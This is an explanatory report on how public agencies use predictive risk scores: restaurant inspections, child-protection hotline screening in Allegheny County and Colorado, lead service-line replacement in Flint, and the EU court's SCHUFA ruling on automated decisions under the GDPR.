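Boston's random forest also used reviews, with little visible benefit, possibly because it included reviews from before a restaurant's last inspection. If a customer complains about mice in March and an inspector visits in April, the inspector has already had a chance to find them. The Santa Clara researchers made a similar mistake in an early version, which made one warning look 100 days earlier than it was.

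The results for reviews are preliminary. The researchers used the same eight closures to set the weight of reviews and to test it, and no inspector acted on the flags. The system also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that never closed. One of the two later improved its inspection score from 84 to 100, so the warning may have been correct and the owner may have fixed the problem.

The Santa Clara paper cites FINDER, a system developed by Google and Harvard that has better field evidence. FINDER used search and location data to identify restaurants whose visitors later searched for symptoms of food poisoning. Health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago sent inspectors to the restaurants it flagged, and 52.3 percent of them were unsafe, compared with 22.7 percent in routine inspections.

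## Screening child protection calls in the United States

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and they lack the capacity to investigate every family. They may leave a child in danger by not investigating, or investigate needlessly and question parents who have done nothing wrong. Grimon and Mills (2026) calculate in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

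In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a hotline screener takes each call, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so screeners mostly have discretion over neglect and other concerns short of abuse.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

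In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that combines hundreds of facts from county databases into one risk score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. The models used earlier reports, criminal records, public mental health treatment, welfare benefits and demographic data.

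Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. The tool labeled scores of 15 or more as high risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 9 or less as low.

If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed the words "mandatory screen-in", a recommendation to investigate. A child who scored 19 for another report and 12 for foster care would show up as a 19 without the recommendation. Only a supervisor could override the recommendation, and the supervisor had to document the reasons. The label applied to 29.3 percent of the children in discretionary reports, and supervisors chose not to investigate 21.0 percent of the children with the label.

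A second version replaced this one in November 2018 and was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study. The new version no longer used data on welfare benefits, and it added a label that made no investigation the default for some low-risk reports.

### When the displayed scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores. The fault mainly caused the tool to read certain facts as zero, so it could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records in the county's databases.

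De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed the scores blindly. If the tool displayed a 12 for two families whose correct scores were 12 and 19, staff who looked only at the display would be equally likely to investigate both. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 reports. The table shows the results for displayed scores between 11 and 15.

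| Displayed score | Share of reports investigated | Share of investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | around 30% | 15% |

Staff were therefore twice as likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low. When the tool displayed "mandatory screen-in" by mistake, they overrode it and did not investigate 43 percent of the reports, compared with 34 percent of all reports with that label. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 21 percent may differ because it counts children rather than reports and covers a longer period.

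The tool influenced which reports staff investigated. The county investigated about 45 percent of all reports both before and after the launch, but the share it investigated among those with a correct foster care score of 18 or more rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families who had correctly received the same scores. This could be automation bias, or staff may have been reluctant to dismiss a call after seeing a high score. Scores that were too low were also probably easier to notice, since a screener could open the database and find a troubling history that the score didn't reflect.

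The study can't show that staff made the right decision about each family. A corrected score is still only a prediction, and screeners could see much of the information behind it, which may be why their decisions matched it. The figures on services give some support to their judgment, but social workers also consider a family's history when deciding whether it needs services.

### Experienced screeners and newcomers

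De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners could catch errors partly because they had learned the job without the tool. If so, the protection would fade as those screeners left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners who arrived later and 49 temporary or occasional ones.

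The researchers found no sign that newcomers were worse at catching errors. For reports without the mandatory label, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. These figures adjust for the displayed score, the allegations and other details of the report.

Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. Senior screeners investigated more often overall, but the difference shrank as the score rose. The researchers estimated that a junior screener was about 10 percentage points less likely than a senior one to investigate a report with a score of 1, but only about 4 percentage points less likely at a score of 20.

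The three groups' cases had similar average scores, but supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for the type of allegation but not for factors such as a caller's tone of voice. They also had no reliable record of which children suffered harm, so they couldn't tell whether senior or junior screeners made better decisions.

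### Black and white families

Cheng and colleagues compared the actual decisions in Allegheny County with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

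The researchers conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity by more than half. Their figures support this, but they compare staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and the county never used it that way. Compared with staff decisions before the tool was introduced, the gap fell by only about 2 points, and without a control group it is impossible to tell how much of that was due to the tool. The cutoff score of 15 also gave the tool alone nearly the largest gap of any cutoff the researchers tried, though staff decisions had a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff.

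A smaller gap doesn't prove that staff used good judgment either. Suppose they had followed the tool in half the cases and tossed a coin in the rest. They would have investigated 60.5 percent of Black children and 50.5 percent of white children, a gap of 10 points. Any overrides unrelated to race would reduce the tool's disparity in the same way, even if they were mistakes.

Screeners had reasons for overriding the tool's scores. Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was in custody. The score was 20, partly because the family had often used public mental health services, but the screener saw little use in investigating the home while the child was locked up. Screeners believed that the tool scored families too high if they had long records at public agencies, which Black families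 more often have. Some also tried to allow for racial bias among the people who report families.

To study race, Cheng and Chouldechova instead compared families with the same displayed score. After the county fixed the fault, screeners were 5.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children. When the researchers accounted for the allegations, the children's ages and other details, the gap fell to 0.7 points, small enough to be chance. This is evidence against screeners treating otherwise identical reports differently because of race. But it doesn't rule out discrimination before screening. If people report Black families for things they would overlook in white ones, the allegations will already reflect that bias.

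### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether such a score protects children comes from a trial that Grimon and Mills conducted in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to review new reports. They could look up a risk score only for randomly chosen households. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children.

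The developers of Allegheny's tool also built this one, but it predicted only whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a 15 meant 14 percent and a 20 meant 48 percent. The model did not use race or the current allegation. It made no recommendation, and teams did not have to look at the score. They recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

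The researchers measured harm by counting six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, across the state, starting 30 days after the report. The figures for the group with scores are the control group's averages plus the estimated effect.

| Visits per 1,000 children | Without scores | With scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (such as emergencies) | 543 | 474 | 0.11 |
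| Injuries | 166 | 132 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | 137 | 121 | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | 45 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 12 | 10 | 0.59 |

Visits of all six kinds fell, but no single change was significant at the 5 percent level. Grimon and Mills therefore combined the six kinds into a harm index, which gives each equal weight however rare it is. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with scores (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, a difference of about 20 children.

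The trial's results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the way they combined them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. A simple count of the relevant hospital visits fell by 13 percent, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.10). The trial is also part of a research program led by the tool's developers, though the hospital records came from outside the agency.

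The results on disparities are less certain. Before the tool could have an effect, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children tended to have more harm-related hospital visits than other children. With scores, the estimated gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but these reductions could all be due to chance. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result because of a problem with a statistical command, which the researchers have since corrected.

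The paper also reports that when teams did not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and that this gap nearly disappeared when they did see them. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Siblings in the same report get the same decision, so 23 children could come from only about ten families.

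### How the score improved decisions

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see the score, and in both groups a high-scoring child was hardly more likely to be investigated than a low-scoring one. Still, the teams that saw scores seem to have chosen better. The children they did not investigate suffered slightly less harm afterward than those not investigated by teams without scores. Since the two groups of families were alike at the start, this suggests that teams with scores were better at recognizing which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had scores, compared with 6 percent when teams did not.

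Grimon and Mills think the score changed what the teams paid attention to. Suppose a family has twelve earlier reports. Without a score, a team might spend most of its discussion working out how serious they were. From a score of 18, the team knows at once that the history is bad and can concentrate on what is new. It might notice that the earlier reports were about a father who has moved out, or that a younger sibling now lives with him.

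The team can also consider whether an investigation would help. Suppose child A has a 40 percent chance of serious harm without an investigation and 38 percent with one, because a social worker already visits the family. Child B's chance would fall from 15 to 5 percent. A ranking by risk puts A first, but investigating B would reduce the chance of harm by five times as much. In the trial, the county had already investigated, during the previous year, 30 percent of the children with the highest score.

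The teams' notes offer some support for this explanation. When teams had scores, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was about the same for words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, including the half where the notes expressed uncertainty. The average discussion didn't get shorter, which fits the idea that teams spent the time they saved on other questions.

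Counting words is an indirect way to measure attention, though. The researchers also can't rule out that any number on the screen, even one that was barely informative, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

### Would more deference have helped?

State law requires some investigations regardless of the score, so the county could not let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

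When the algorithm and the team would have made the same choice, they used the child's actual hospital record. When only the team had investigated, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the algorithm. When only the algorithm would have investigated, they estimated the child's harm as

max(y − R, H),

where y is the harm the child actually suffered, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the lowest possible value of the index, for a child with no relevant hospital visits. A child with a harm index of 1.5 would therefore have an index of 1.0 if an investigation reduced harm by 0.5.

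In the simulation, teams with scores did better than the algorithm alone for any benefit below one standard deviation, a range the researchers consider realistic. The difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that people improved on the algorithm. But the algorithm had no clear advantage even under assumptions that favored it.

The study also examined whether the county should have required teams to investigate every child with a very high score, as Allegheny's label tries to do. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the scores and 0.1 above average when they could, though this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Teams that could see the scores were already finding most of the children such a rule would have caught, so it would have added many investigations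 for little benefit.

Letting the algorithm decide would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm. In another simulation, an algorithm given advance information about which children would suffer the most harm did better than the teams if investigations were very effective. No real algorithm can have this information, but the result suggests that a better algorithm might still do better than the teams.

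### Which scores caseworkers noticed

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. When they had access to a score, they looked at it after their initial discussion.

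Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". They seem to have read the scale as running from "leave alone" to "investigate", with middle scores meaning uncertainty. But a child with a score of 8 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, and even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35 percent chance. The tool displayed these percentages, but nobody discussed them in the transcripts.

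Caseworkers accepted a score that matched their decision, but when it didn't match, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it didn't take the current allegation into account. In one neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker pointed out that the child was not malnourished and had soap to wash with, and the team decided not to investigate.

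Many of these criticisms were reasonable, since the tool didn't use the current allegation. But caseworkers never criticized scores that matched their judgment, although those scores had the same flaws. This looks like confirmation bias in favor of the team's first impression.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times toward more intervention. One team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had planned no new action on alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but after seeing a score of 20 it alerted the staff handling that case.

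This seems to contradict Grimon and Mills, who found that scores improved decisions. Timing may explain the difference. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after forming an opinion, so it could only confirm or challenge that opinion. In the randomized trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation and then continued their discussion, so it could still affect what they talked about. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The transcripts also come from one county's first experience with the tool, and a researcher reading them would notice a reversed decision more easily than a question prompted by the score.

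### Predicting harm or predicting contact with agencies

Critics object that these tools don't predict abuse or neglect. The first Allegheny tool predicted another call to the hotline or a placement in foster care, and both depend on what other people do. An angry neighbor who keeps reporting a safe family makes the prediction of another report come true, and repeated reports can also create a feedback loop. If nobody reports a child who is being hurt, the data contain no sign of the harm, which is a form of selective labels.

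The objection applies especially to poor families. A screener told Cheng and colleagues that a family on welfare would get a higher score than a comparable family with private insurance, because private therapists' records don't reach the county. The county has replied that receiving benefits was associated with lower scores for 45 percent of families. But that figure covers only one input, and a supervisor pointed out that poor families may also have more public mental health or criminal records.

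According to Grimon and Mills, the developers justify predicting foster care by arguing that removal is one of the firmer signs of serious danger in an agency's own records, even though officials have some discretion over it. Grimon and Mills also checked the Colorado scores against hospital records that the developers did not have. Among families whose scores the teams couldn't see, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment. This pattern held across the main racial, ethnic, gender and income groups.

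This is good evidence that the score contains information about harm as well as contact with agencies. It doesn't show that the score is equally accurate for rich and poor families, because higher scores can go with more harm within each group even if poor children get higher scores than rich children in equal danger. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure, since most injuries have nothing to do with maltreatment. A more direct test would compare the scores of children who later suffered similar harm but whose parents had used public services to different degrees.

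## Finding and replacing lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, stopped buying water from Detroit's system and began drawing it from the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the river water properly, so it corroded the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, and lead from them got into the drinking water. Two years later the city began replacing the lines, but it didn't know which homes had lead ones. It could find out what a pipe was made of by digging, whereas nobody can fully check whether a child protection score is right.

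### How the model scored a pipe

The city had more than 100,000 handwritten index cards about its service lines, and a set of annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with the results of later pipe inspections. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines, about a quarter had another material in at least part of the line. Of 84 recorded as having lead, 24 had copper throughout.

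A service line has a public part under the street and a private part that runs into the house. The program replaced a line if either part was lead or galvanized steel. In this section, "hazardous" refers to these lines.

The researchers combined the old records with water tests, more than 3,000 state inspections of the private half of service lines, and the city's data on all 55,893 land parcels. They used gradient boosting to estimate the probability that each half of a line was hazardous. A second model then moved the estimates for precincts with few results toward the city average, much as Greece's Eva did for small groups of travelers. A home's age, value and location were the most useful predictors.

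The researchers' early data was very unrepresentative. By late September 2016, crews had found lead in the public half of the line at 165 of 171 homes, but those homes were mostly in three neighborhoods where officials expected lead. In November the researchers estimated that the city would have to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines. It has since replaced about 11,500. About a third of Flint's homes were empty, which may explain some of the difference, but selective labels probably explain a good deal of it.

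### Cheap holes to learn from

To get better data, the researchers persuaded the city to use hydrovac trucks, which loosen soil with a jet of water and suck it up. A hydrovac can expose both halves of a line where they meet, for as little as $250. It can't get through pavement, so 20 to 25 percent of attempts failed.

The city let the researchers choose many of the homes for these test digs. They chose some to represent the whole city and others to learn more about a particular kind of home. They also proposed a more systematic method, which draws homes at random but is more likely to pick those where the model's prediction is uncertain. A test dig at a home with a 99 percent chance of lead would probably do little to improve the model. In simulations, the method concentrated on homes with around a 70 percent chance of lead.

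Abernethy and colleagues tested the method by simulating the city's work on 6,506 homes whose pipe materials were already known. In the simulation, the method cut the share of replacement visits that found only safe pipe from 18.8 to 2.0 percent, and the cost of each hazardous line removed from $5,818 to $5,196. But the researchers counted only the first 4,500 replacement visits, because the simulated city would otherwise have run out of hazardous lines. A real program also has to look for the last hazardous lines, and a smaller share of its visits will find one as fewer remain.

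### What a wrong dig costs

A contractor received about $5,000 for replacing a line and $2,500 for digging up a safe one and filling in the hole. If h is the hit rate, the cost per hazardous line removed is

5,000 + 2,500 × (1 − h) / h.

If crews instead start with a $250 test dig at every home and do a full dig only where they find a hazardous line, the cost is 5,000 + 250 / h. The table shows the results of both formulas for hit rates from the Flint program and the simulation.

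| Hit rate | Wrong digs per hazardous line removed | Cost per line with full digs only | Cost per line with test digs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | $5,100 | $5,300 |
| 81% | 0.2 | $5,600 | $5,300 |
| 70% | 0.4 | $6,100 | $5,400 |
| 15% | 5.7 | $19,200 | $6,700 |
| 3% | 32 | $85,800 | $13,300 |

Raising the hit rate from 81 to 98 percent saves only about $500 per line, because replacing a pipe costs far more than digging an occasional unnecessary hole. If the hit rate falls to 15 percent, the cost per line more than triples.

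Cheap tests limit that damage. A test pays for itself if it costs less than the expected waste from digging without one, which is $2,500 times the chance that the pipe is safe. At $250 a test, testing pays for any home with less than a 90 percent chance of a hazardous line, or about 87 percent after allowing for tests that fail. A city with cheap tests can therefore use a much less accurate model.

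### Why Flint stopped following the ranking

The best account of what happened next is Alexis Madrigal's article for *The Atlantic*, reprinted by Route Fifty as *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). Through 2017, crews inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70 percent. The 8,833 inspections appear to include test digs, some of which the researchers chose for what they could learn from them. Counting only replacement visits, Abernethy and colleagues report a hit rate of 81 percent up to September 2017.

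The city then gave a $5 million contract to AECOM, a large engineering firm. By mid-December 2018, AECOM's crews had examined 10,531 properties and found hazardous lines at 1,567, or 15 percent.

Part of the problem was a bad handover. AECOM signed its contract on December 28, 2017, about three months after the previous manager's contract ended, so the two teams never worked together. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said he had received only a map of where lead was likely. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his team had offered a database with a score for every address, and that Wong had not answered five emails.

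Other changes were deliberate. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and Wong said the administration didn't want to have to explain to a council member why a district had none. Residents complained when crews dug at a neighbor's house and skipped theirs, so the city began digging at every house on chosen blocks. Wong also doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe.

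Residents had good reason to doubt official assurances about their water, and a low score did not prove that a pipe was safe. A map from BlueConduit (2022), the modelers' company, shows a home with a 91 percent chance of having a hazardous line next to homes with chances of 14 and 12 percent. If those scores were accurate, about one in seven or eight homes with scores like the neighbors' would have had a hazardous line.

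The new policy sent crews to many places where almost no homes had lead pipes. From January to August 2018, they examined 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found hazardous lines at 46, or 4 percent. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, they examined only 163 homes and found hazardous lines at 156, or 96 percent. If the city had moved 500 digs from the Second Ward to the Fifth, crews would have found about 400 hazardous lines instead of about 19, even at the 80 percent hit rate the model predicted there.

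In mid-2018, the city also stopped hydrovac digging, after workers found that they had missed some lead because the holes were too small. Weaver preferred full excavation because it gave residents certainty. The state, which was paying for much of the work, objected to the cost. It would reimburse an average of at most $5,000 per replaced line unless it had approved more, according to terms quoted in a letter to the city (Epkey, 2018). The state argued that stopping hydrovac digging would take Flint over that limit, but Wheeler (2018), replying for the city, strongly disagreed. The attorney general's office later warned that it would suspend reimbursements, according to Bridge Magazine.

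### How much of the fall was due to the model?

The drop from 70 to 15 percent makes the model look better than it was. Abernethy and colleagues write that the model mainly guided test digs and had less influence on which homes got replacements, because those decisions were more political. But Route Fifty reports that the 2017 team generally followed the model. Perhaps the team relied on it more toward the end of the year, when the manager put the hit rate well above 80 percent. The team had concentrated on areas where officials expected lead even without a model.

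Fewer hazardous lines also remained to be found in 2018. The court-ordered program eventually covered about 28,400 homes and replaced nearly 11,000 lines. Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves roughly 4,800 hazardous lines among 19,600 homes, or about 24 percent. Even a perfect ranking would have found hazardous lines in at most 4,800 of AECOM's 10,531 digs, or about 45 percent, so no model could have kept the hit rate at 70 percent.

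These figures are rough because the counts come from different sources, but they suggest that choosing homes at random would have produced a hit rate of about 24 percent, well above the city's 15 percent. The shortfall can be explained by the city digging most in the two wards where the model expected the least lead, but not by a drop in the number of hazardous lines remaining.

The evidence from after the city returned to the model is better because it compares homes in the same year. A local news report from *MLive*, reposted by the modelers' company, BlueConduit, gives a 2019 hit rate of 64 percent at homes the model had put first and 3 percent at homes it had not rated likely to have hazardous lines. Both BlueConduit and the plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in the report had an interest in making the model look good, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless the ranking was useful.

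### Every home, but in order of risk

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and other plaintiffs sued over Flint's water in 2016 and reached a settlement with the city and state in 2017. In February 2019 the parties agreed to resume using the model. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city would start with up to 5,200 addresses that were most likely to have a hazardous line, based on the model's predictions. The final list had about 4,000 addresses. With limited exceptions, the city had to finish work at those homes before it dug anywhere else.

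The settlement originally required the city to dig at 18,000 homes, but the parties later extended it to every eligible home. After that, the ranking could no longer help the city avoid many unnecessary digs, but it could still help crews remove lead pipes sooner. Suppose crews must dig at the 1,000 remaining homes, 200 of which have lead pipes, and can dig at 100 a month. In random order, a household with lead pipes waits about five months on average. If a perfect ranking puts those 200 homes first, the average wait is one month.

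Flint's approach was a sensible compromise between digging in order of risk and digging everywhere. Nobody had to rely on a model's prediction that their pipe was safe, and the families most likely to have lead pipes didn't have to wait while crews dug up copper ones elsewhere. It was also expensive, and Flint could do it only because the state and federal governments paid.

By 2020 the two sides had nearly swapped positions. The city now wanted to skip almost all of the 180 homes in two neighborhoods, University Park and Smith Village, because its records dated them to the 1990s or later. The plaintiffs wanted the city to dig there. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 homes, and crews had already found them at three of the eight they had examined. Elsewhere in Flint, crews had dug at 100 homes recorded as built in 2000 or later and found lead at two.

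In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the likelihood of finding a hazardous line "addresses only the question of priority". A low likelihood did not excuse the city from digging at homes where residents agreed. He based the ruling on the settlement, so it doesn't require other cities to dig everywhere.

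### Finishing the work

The settlement gave the city about three years to replace the pipes, but the city missed its deadlines and the work took more than eight. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* reports that the plaintiffs returned to court six times. In March 2024 the court held the city in contempt, and in May the state said it would take over the remaining work. The wasted digs of 2018 contributed to the delays, as did the pandemic, poor outreach to residents, and unrepaired lawns and sidewalks.

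The city and state completed the court-ordered work in mid-2025, but some hazardous lines outside the settlement remained. The city has since replaced roughly 500 more lines, according to the State of Michigan (2026). On August 3, 2026, after inspections at about 31,930 addresses, the mayor marked the replacement of the last active lead line the city knew about (City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*). Others may remain because some owners had refused to let crews in.

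### When "no lead" is wrong

If the model wrongly predicts lead, the crew discovers the mistake the same day, and the city loses $2,500. If it wrongly predicts a safe pipe and nobody digs, a family may drink from a lead pipe for decades and may stop using a filter. Lead can impair children's mental development. Nobody will notice this mistake unless someone inspects the pipe for another reason.

Abernethy and colleagues tested their model on 1,606 homes held back from training. They report a false-positive rate of 3 percent and a false-negative rate of 27 percent, but they seem to have switched the two. Elsewhere they say the model identified 97 percent of hazardous lines, which means it missed 3 percent. Their reported accuracy of 91.6 percent also fits only if the model wrongly flagged 27 percent of safe lines.

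The model missed 3 percent of hazardous lines, but a family told that its pipe is safe needs to know how often "safe" predictions are wrong. The paper's figures imply that about 77 percent of the test homes had hazardous lines. The model would then have called about 300 homes safe, and about 37 of those, or one in eight, would have been hazardous. Hazardous lines were less common in Flint as a whole. If 39 percent of homes had them, as in the court-ordered program, and the error rates stayed the same, about 2.6 percent of "safe" predictions would be wrong. That is close to the 3 percent hit rate at homes the model had not prioritized in 2019, though the two groups of homes were defined differently.

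### What federal rules accept

US drinking water rules now allow cities to use predictions in their pipe inventories if their drinking water regulator, usually the state, agrees. Most water systems have until the end of 2037 to identify every service line of unknown material. *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), guidance from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), encourages them to use approved predictive models, including AI. The model can be as simple as inspecting a random sample of a city's unknown pipes and, if none are lead, listing the rest as non-lead.

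The rules also require random checks of pipes already listed as non-lead, usually by the end of 2034. According to EPA (2024), a city must look at each sampled pipe in at least two places. A city with fewer than 1,500 of these pipes must check 20 percent of them, and no city has to check more than 384. A city can get a waiver if it did equally strict checks before November 2027.

Suppose a city has used a model to list 20,000 pipes as non-lead, so it must check 381 of them. If four turn out to be lead, the best estimate is that about 210 of the 20,000 are lead, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 60 to 540. If the city finds no lead in the 381, some of the 20,000 may still be lead. The check would miss all the lead pipes about 5 percent of the time if there were 155 of them, and about 38 percent of the time if there were 50.

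A random check can reveal a bad model, but it can't show that a particular family's pipe is safe. If the city finds lead, it has to tell the state where the pipes are and how it had classified them. If the method is unreliable, the city may have to move other homes back to the unknown list. Refusals can also distort the result, because a city that can't get into a house picks another at random. If owners of old rental houses refuse more often, the check will make the inventory look too accurate.

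The rules exempt a line from the random checks if records show it was installed after a lead ban. In one of EPA's examples, a water system has no individual records for 30 homes, but it lists their lines as non-lead and leaves them out of the checks because the neighborhood was built after a local ban. Flint made a similar argument about University Park and Smith Village. The age of a house is weaker evidence than a record of the pipe, because builders can connect a new house to an old line. If a city exempts a lead line because the house is new, its random checks won't catch the mistake.

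## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

Public bodies that use risk scores usually point out that a person makes the final decision. In the European Union (EU) this is also a legal argument, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts only decisions "based solely on automated processing". In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, weakened that argument by ruling that a score can itself be the automated decision, even if somebody else acts on it.

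### A refused loan in Germany

The case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, saying these were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

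The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the score.

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, so the harder question was whether a score could be a decision. The CJEU (2023) held that it could, because the GDPR uses the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

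The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law that would leave applicants unable to use their right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorizes them and protects the people affected. Public bodies will mostly need the third exception. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorize. But such a law must at least let people give their side, challenge the decision and ask for a human to step in. A tax authority can therefore rely heavily on a score, as long as parliament has passed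 a suitable law.

The ruling did not settle OQ's own case. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. Its judges already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

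### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Wiesbaden court asked about lenders that draw "strongly" on a score, and the CJEU answered that the score must play "a determining role". Neither court gave a percentage. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU took that finding from the Wiesbaden court.

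A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. The table shows two made-up banks, each with 100 low-scoring applicants. It also shows how many similar applicants each bank refused in a test where staff could not see the score.

| | Refused when staff saw the score | Refused when staff did not see it | Refusals due to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Bank B | 70 | 20 | 50 |

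Bank A fits "almost all cases" better, but its staff would have refused nearly all of these people anyway because of their low incomes or existing debts. The score harms applicants far more at bank B, even though 30 of the 100 still get a loan there. A court that looked only at refusal rates would probably apply Article 22 to the score at bank A but might not at bank B. Article 22 is meant to protect people from the risks of automated evaluation, so counting how many outcomes the score changed would make more sense.

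Few banks will have run such a test, so a court would usually need other evidence. If a bank has a cutoff, the court could compare applicants just above and just below it, as Albright did with arrested people in Kentucky. Suppose the bank lends to 75 percent of applicants just above the cutoff and 10 percent just below. Their finances are almost the same, so the score probably causes most of the gap. The court could also look at the bank's instructions to staff. A rule requiring a manager's approval to lend below the cutoff, or a target that gives staff two minutes per application, would suggest the score decides most cases.

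An applicant can't collect this evidence alone, because the bank has the records. A regulator is better placed to, and the GDPR requires organizations to be able to show that they process personal data lawfully. But SCHUFA doesn't make the loan decisions and may not know how each bank uses its scores. The same score could count as an automated decision or as mere information, depending on whether the bank that receives it follows it.

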